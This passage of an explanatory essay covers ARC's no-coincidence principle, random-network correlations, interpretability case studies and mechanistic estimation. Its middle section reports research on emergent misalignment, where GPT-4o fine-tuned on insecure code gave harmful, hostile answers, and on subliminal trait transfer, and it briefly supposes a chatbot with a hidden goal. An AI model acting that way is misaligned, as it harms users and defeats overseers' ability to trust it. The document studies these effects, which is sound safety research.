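A round makes progress only if the old verifier rejects the translated versions of at least a fixed share of its mistakes. De Bona assumes that such a translation always exists, and calls this assumption Reduction-Regularity. If the share is 10%, each round removes a tenth of the remaining mistakes, and 88 rounds reduce them from 1% to less than one in a million.

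If the translation takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the circuit's size, each round can double the exponent in the limit on the verifier's running time. After 88 rounds, the exponent can be 2^88 times as large. The verifier still formally runs in polynomial time, but it would take too long for any computer to run.

De Bona considers the assumption quite reasonable, because translating a circuit through several other problems would probably remove whatever structure caused the verifier's mistake. But a translation can also add structure. ARC's construction, for example, always produces circuits that leave their first 2n wires unchanged. A verifier that accepts too easily might accept all of them for this reason, and the second check would then remove no mistakes. A commenter on *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* did not see why the assumption should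 be true.

The result could count against the conjecture, because it shows that the conjecture implies a stronger statement, which is harder to believe. How strong that statement is depends on the verifier's running time. In discussing the result, ARC noted that if the running time rose only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed share of mistakes, one could make ε smaller than the share that a single circuit represents. The verifier would then make no mistakes, so the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC thought it unlikely that anyone could show this easily. De Bona is inclined to think that the conjecture is false, but his theorem does not prove that.

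### Random neural networks in place of circuits

Reversible circuits are convenient for calculation, but ARC is interested in neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson looked for a kind of random network that behaves enough like a random function to play the same role. They studied untrained networks, whose weights are still random.

A network of this kind has layers of n units. Each unit takes a randomly weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function σ to it. The weights come from a bell curve, scaled so that signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. The question is whether two different inputs lead to nearly independent outputs.

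The answer depends on how the correlation between the two signals changes from one layer to the next. Dunbar and Aaronson show that, in a very wide network, a correlation of k becomes

c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + c₃k³ + …

The coefficients depend on σ, are nonnegative, and add up to 1. The first, c₀, is the square of σ's average value divided by the average of σ², where both averages are over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

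If the average of σ is zero, c₀ is zero. Unless σ is a straight line through the origin, at least some of the remaining weight is on k² or higher powers, which are smaller than k when k is between 0 and 1. The correlation therefore shrinks in every layer and is close to zero after enough layers. The same argument applies to negative correlations. If the average of σ is not zero, c₀ is positive, and two uncorrelated signals become correlated again in the next layer.

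This gives the main theorem, that the outputs of a sufficiently wide network approach independence as it gets deeper exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero. The inputs must not be multiples of one another, since signals that start out identical remain identical.

The most familiar activation function, ReLU, fails the test. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so its average is about 0.4. Two signals that start with no correlation have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for every input, up to scale, much as a deep random circuit with AND gates does. Subtracting the average from ReLU solves the problem. A correlation of 0.50 then falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 over the next three layers.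 The function tanh, an S-shaped curve symmetric about zero, needs no adjustment.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a neural network version of ARC's conjecture, for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. Each input is either 1 or −1. They replace P with the property that no input makes all n outputs negative. As before, a verifier should accept every network with the property, given suitable advice, and reject 99% of random networks, whatever advice it receives.

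As stated, though, the property does not seem to be rare. Each of the 2^n inputs has a 1 in 2^n chance of making all n outputs negative, so the expected number that do is one. If the outputs are independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input and so have the property by luck, the same share as for the circuit that leaves n wires alone. A verifier cannot accept all of these and also reject 99% of random networks. Restricting the property to half of the outputs could make it rare. The expected number of inputs that make all of those outputs negative would then be 2^(n/2), and the chance that no input does so would be about e^(−2^(n/2)).

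Even with this repair, the default estimate would have weaker support than the one for circuits. The theorem relies on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width. It also establishes only that the dependence between outputs shrinks as a power of the width, whereas for reversible circuits the dependence is exponentially small. Dunbar and Aaronson note that a network might need to be exponentially wide to match this. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

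As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof, refutation or revised version of ARC's conjecture. When ARC published the post, it had not worked directly on the conjecture for some time.

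## What surprising behaviour shows about mechanisms inside neural networks

Unlike the networks that Dunbar and Aaronson studied, a trained neural network has weights that are far from random. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps. Each step slightly lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Nobody designs the resulting calculation, so people usually notice what a network does long before they know how. The no-coincidence principle suggests a way to reason from the behaviour to a mechanism.

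### Thirty odd replies

The inference has five steps:

1. Describe the behaviour precisely enough to count it.
2. Choose a default estimate of how often it would occur without a special cause.
3. Count the search, including other behaviours that would have seemed just as striking.
4. Compare the surprise with the size of the search.
5. If the surprise is much larger, ask what kinds of reason could be behind it.

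Suppose a chatbot has a default chance of one in a million per conversation of ending a recipe with "The lighthouse is dark tonight," so that seeing it carries about 20 bits of surprise. Someone who searches a million conversations should expect to find one such reply, and has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Picking one conversation out of a million also takes about 20 bits, so the search accounts for all the surprise and there is no mechanism to look for.

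Suppose the same sentence ends 30 out of 1,000 conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance is about 2.4 × 10^−123, or 407 bits of surprise. People may have noticed the sentence only because it was odd, so we should also count all the other sentences that would have seemed equally odd. Even if there were a billion billion of them, that would subtract only about 60 bits, and the remaining 347 are still far too many for luck to be a serious possibility.

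Either the replies share a cause or the default estimate was wrong. If the sentence comes from a well-known poem, one in a million was far too low. A software fault might have sent one reply to 30 people, in which case the chatbot produced the sentence only once, and the chance of that in so many conversations is about 1 in 1,000. The sentence might be in the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions for every conversation, or the training data might include a cookery website that ends its recipes this way. The network might also have a hidden goal that the sentence somehow serves.

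The 407 bits are evidence against luck, but they do not favour one of these causes over another. Suppose someone thinks that a fault in the prompt is 1,000 times as likely as a hidden goal, and that either would produce about 30 such replies. After seeing the replies, that person should still think the prompt is 1,000 times as likely. Only a test for which the two explanations predict different results can change this ratio. For example, if the system prompt is responsible, the replies should stop when the operator removes it.

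### Two surprises that came from training

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI language model, by training it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws and does not mention them. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, compared with almost none from the original model. They had selected the eight questions, and the rate was lower on a wider set, but selecting questions could not produce a difference this large.

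Control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the flawed code was not enough by itself, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network. At each layer, a network's activations are a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the activations separately for harmful and harmless answers, and the difference between the two averages gave them a single direction in this space. Removing the activations' component along this direction suppressed most of the harmful answers, even in models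 fine-tuned on different data.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a second network to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature controlled the harmful behaviour especially well. In the original model's training data, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the misalignment.

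Much of emergent misalignment therefore seems to come from a few internal directions. The default estimate was wrong because it relied on flawed code and hostile answers being unrelated, but the network processes them partly in the same way. The experiments do not show how later layers turn a direction into a particular answer, or rule out other mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour. But they give little reason to suspect a hidden goal from before the fine-tuning, since the training data can account for the effect.

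Subliminal learning looks even more like a coincidence. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only the plain lists and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The preference generally did not pass between models that started from different weights.

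Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d. For a given input, let g list how sensitive the output is to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d, the sum of the products of matching entries in g and d. Training the student to imitate the teacher changes the student's weights by a small positive multiple of (g·d)g. The dot product of this change with d measures how far the student moves towards the teacher. It is a positive multiple of (g·d)², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or has no effect in that direction.

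This explains why the trait can pass through unrelated data and why the models need the same starting weights. But the proof covers only one small training step in which the student sees the teacher's full output, while real fine-tuning takes many steps and uses only the text the teacher wrote. Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the transfer depends mainly on the few places in the text where a teacher with a different preference would have chosen a different word or number. Leaving these places out of training removed most of the effect.

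### Training as selection

ARC applies the principle to the success of a whole network. A trained network has a far lower loss than a random one, which is extremely surprising by default, so something in its structure must make it succeed. A researcher at ARC puts this low loss in the same category as a random reversible circuit that leaves every input unchanged.

We can check the argument with numbers from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks published in January 2026. One network takes ten numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. It has 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Over 10,000 random lists, that is about 29,000 bits of surprise. At 32 bits per weight, the network takes up fewer than 14,000 bits. If every possible setting of the weights produced random guesses, we should not expect even one to do this well, so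 by Hilton's rule there should be a reason for the network's accuracy.

Training is a vast search for networks with low loss, which explains how this network arose but not how it finds the second-largest number. Picking the best of a billion billion random networks could account for only 60 bits of surprise. Training can account for much more because each step builds on earlier ones, as in Wolfram's search for long-lived automata.

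Selection during training could still produce surprising behaviour without any mechanism inside the network that explains it. Suppose training drew random networks until one happened to have an unusually high average output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) accepts that the only explanation would then be that the network got lucky and training selected it for that. So when a surprise is small enough for such a search to produce, selection may be the whole explanation.

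AlphaZero is a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training are enough to reconstruct its whole network, but they don't make the network's properties any easier to understand. The same is true of pi and the short program that generates it. The ARC researcher suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs that produce the network, each longer than the last but faster to run. He admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

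### Explanations as long as the network

ARC allows an explanation to be about as long as the network itself. It argues that it would be another outrageous coincidence if an object contained much more structure than its own description could hold. An explanation of that length is still compact compared with directly checking every possible text. There are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 items drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, so even an explanation containing a trillion numbers would be tiny in comparison. No person could read an explanation that long, but ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use, whether or not people can understand them.

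A commenter on ARC's post about circuits asked whether saying that a network had learned a compressed lookup table of its training data and interpolated between the entries would count as an explanation. Neyman replied that the explanation would have to contain the same regularities as the network, such as the fact that "Barack" is usually followed by "Obama". The commenter suspected that most of a language model's success comes from such knowledge, so even a correct explanation might reveal little about whether the model is dangerous. If so, ARC's principle could be true of language models but less useful than ARC hopes. A network that finds the second-largest number is a better test because it has no facts about the world to store.

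### Wolfram's computations that happen to work

In a 2024 essay, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram drew a different conclusion from the success of training. He replaced neural networks with simple grids in which each cell follows one of a few cellular automaton rules. He trained them much as he had evolved his long-lived automata, but by changing which rule applied at a random position. The grids learned to compute simple functions. Each run found a different solution, and most of the solutions showed no mechanism he could recognise.

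He concluded that training finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit together and do the job, rather than assembling a mechanism from parts with clear purposes. This is like building a wall from stones found in a field. If he is right, we can explain why training succeeds in general, but there may be no way to explain how a particular network works that is much simpler than running it.

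In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) compared thousands of recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, on memory and decision-making tasks. Networks that performed equally well could have very different internal solutions. This suggests that chance has a large influence on which solution training finds, but it does not show that any of the solutions lacks an explanation.

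### Networks that people have decoded

The best-known counterexample to Wolfram's view is a network that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs, and much later in training it also began to answer the others correctly. Guessing the answers to all of the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs correctly would have about 61,000 bits of surprise, and training had not selected the network for its answers to any of them.

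Nanda and colleagues found the reason in the network's weights. The network turns each number a into the sine and cosine of 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k. It then uses trigonometric identities to combine these into the sine and cosine for a + b. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. Summing over several values of k widens the gap, because no wrong answer scores close to 1 for all of them. When Nanda and colleagues removed the parts of the calculation that used these values of k, the network's performance collapsed, while removing the rest did no harm.

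Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023) later showed that modest changes to the network could lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same task. Wolfram therefore seems right that the solution depends on accidents of training, but people can describe the mechanism behind both solutions to this task.

An explanation can sound convincing and still leave out much of what a network does. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations by turning them into proofs that a network reaches a certain accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, one could prove a network's exact accuracy by checking all 16.8 million lists. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the network works, for example that it attends most to the largest number and copies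 it to the output.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations led to better guarantees. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A proof has to allow for the worst-case effect of each small, apparently unstructured error, and these allowances add up. A heuristic argument could assume that most of the errors cancel out, which is one reason ARC does not insist on proofs.

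Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. For 45% of the networks, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy faster than by checking every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which suggests those explanations missed something important.

### Behaviour that remains unexplained

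Large language models are much harder to interpret. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the calculations behind individual answers from one of the company's models, and reported that their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a commentator's account of the field, describes methods that worked on simplified networks but failed on real language models, and reports that different teams' maps of the same model disagreed.

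ARC's tiny networks show that model size is not the only problem, though it may contribute to these failures. The smallest network ARC describes has 10 weights. It takes two numbers, outputs which is smaller, and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

This network has one output for each position, and its answer depends on the sign of the difference between the two outputs. For inputs x₀ and x₁, the difference is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. The plane of possible inputs divides into six regions, each with its own values of a₀ and a₁. In four of the regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, so a₀ and a₁ must be nearly equal there. They agree to about one part in 2,048, and the small mismatch accounts for the observed error rate.

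ARC judges such explanations by adding up the surprise they contain and the surprise they leave over. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing a₀ and a₁ in four regions adds 4, and the near-equality in the other two adds about 22. Almost no surprise is left over, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied. This standard makes sense because training can produce only a limited amount of unexplained coincidence. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets it, though nobody has measured the selection directly.

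ARC believes that it more or less fully understands a second network, which has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It does not yet understand the network with 432 weights as well. Some of that network's 16 internal units track the largest number so far, or the largest number when one position is left out. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand with 22 units that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections that nobody has matched to the handmade design, and small errors in the approximate descriptions build up.

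This is the best evidence here for Wolfram's view, because the network performs a simple task and every weight can be inspected. It is not decisive, since ARC's partial success shows that the network has real structure, and nobody has shown that the rest cannot be explained. But we can infer from the 29,000 bits of surprise only that there is a reason for the accuracy, and that reason is still not easy to find.

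### The matching sampling principle

Researchers can disagree about whether an explanation is good enough. In 2025, ARC proposed a more practical test, the matching sampling principle. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs, which could be an accuracy, a loss or the probability of a particular failure.

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The principle is that some estimator, given a suitable explanation of the network, can be at least as accurate in about the same time by reasoning from the network's structure. The explanation's length can be at most a fixed multiple of the network's size.

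ARC calls such an estimator mechanistic, though it has no formal definition of the word. Like the deductive arguments that Christiano and colleagues look for, the estimator must not assume that unchecked outputs resemble checked ones. For example, a crude argument might suggest that a network with 100-bit inputs has an average output of 0. If the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would estimate it as 100/2^100.

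ARC believes mechanistic estimators can compete with sampling because a difference that sampling detects should have a reason. Suppose a circuit's output seems equally likely to be 1 or 0, but its true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. One possible reason is that several gates share an input, which can be included in an explanation. Another is that only the first 10 input bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. That share is well within the range of chance, so there is nothing more to explain, and the estimator can use its computing time to check the 1,024 cases.

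In the first version of the principle, the explanation could simply state the answer. To prevent this, ARC lets part of the input vary and requires one explanation to work, on average, for all the resulting questions. In the version that matters in practice, an algorithm must build the explanation during training, in about the same time that training takes.

Knowing the mechanism has the greatest potential advantage over sampling when events are rare. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, it would take about 10^18 random runs to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately with about a million samples and multiply the results.

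ARC's clearest success is with networks whose weights are random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied the standard type of network in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. Their method calculates how each layer changes the known distribution of the inputs, without running any input through the network. It tracks averages, how pairs of units vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

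Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and under some technical conditions, their method needs less time than sampling to reach the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks of width 256, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method began to do worse than sampling.

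Wu and colleagues also estimated the chance that an output exceeds a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers. Their method used as much computing time as drawing 5,695 samples, and its relative error was below 30% for events so rare that plain sampling would need about 100 times as many samples to produce one. With the same computing time, plain sampling would usually have estimated the chance as zero.

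ARC then organised a public contest to improve on these results, and strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling entirely. The first main phase used networks with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. For the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

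*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's summary prepared with the help of a language model, describes a mechanistic entry that reduced the error of one version of ARC's method by 77% at layer 32. The entry's error was still almost eight times that of a sampling method that runs the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs, though this comparison is rough because the two methods used different amounts of computation. Several of the leading sampling methods also used the network's structure, for example by skipping units that almost never become active.

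The contest result is stronger evidence against ARC's expectation than against the principle, because the principle requires only that a good mechanistic method exist. But Wu and colleagues do not know whether such a method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, even for networks with random weights.

ARC ultimately cares about trained networks, where its record is weaker. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about work that included small trained language models, Hilton reported that methods that use the network's internals estimated the chance of rare outputs better than plain sampling. Sampling that deliberately favours the inputs most likely to produce the rare output did better still. In 2025, ARC made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the final weights are trained.

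ARC's estimate was far more efficient than sampling for the network with 10 weights, and about as efficient for the one with 32. For the one with 432, ARC would consider just matching sampling a major breakthrough. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk from the end of August, Hilton (2026) still described the target as surprisingly difficult.

A network can contain structure that is infeasible to find from its finished weights, so ARC hopes to record that structure as it forms during training.
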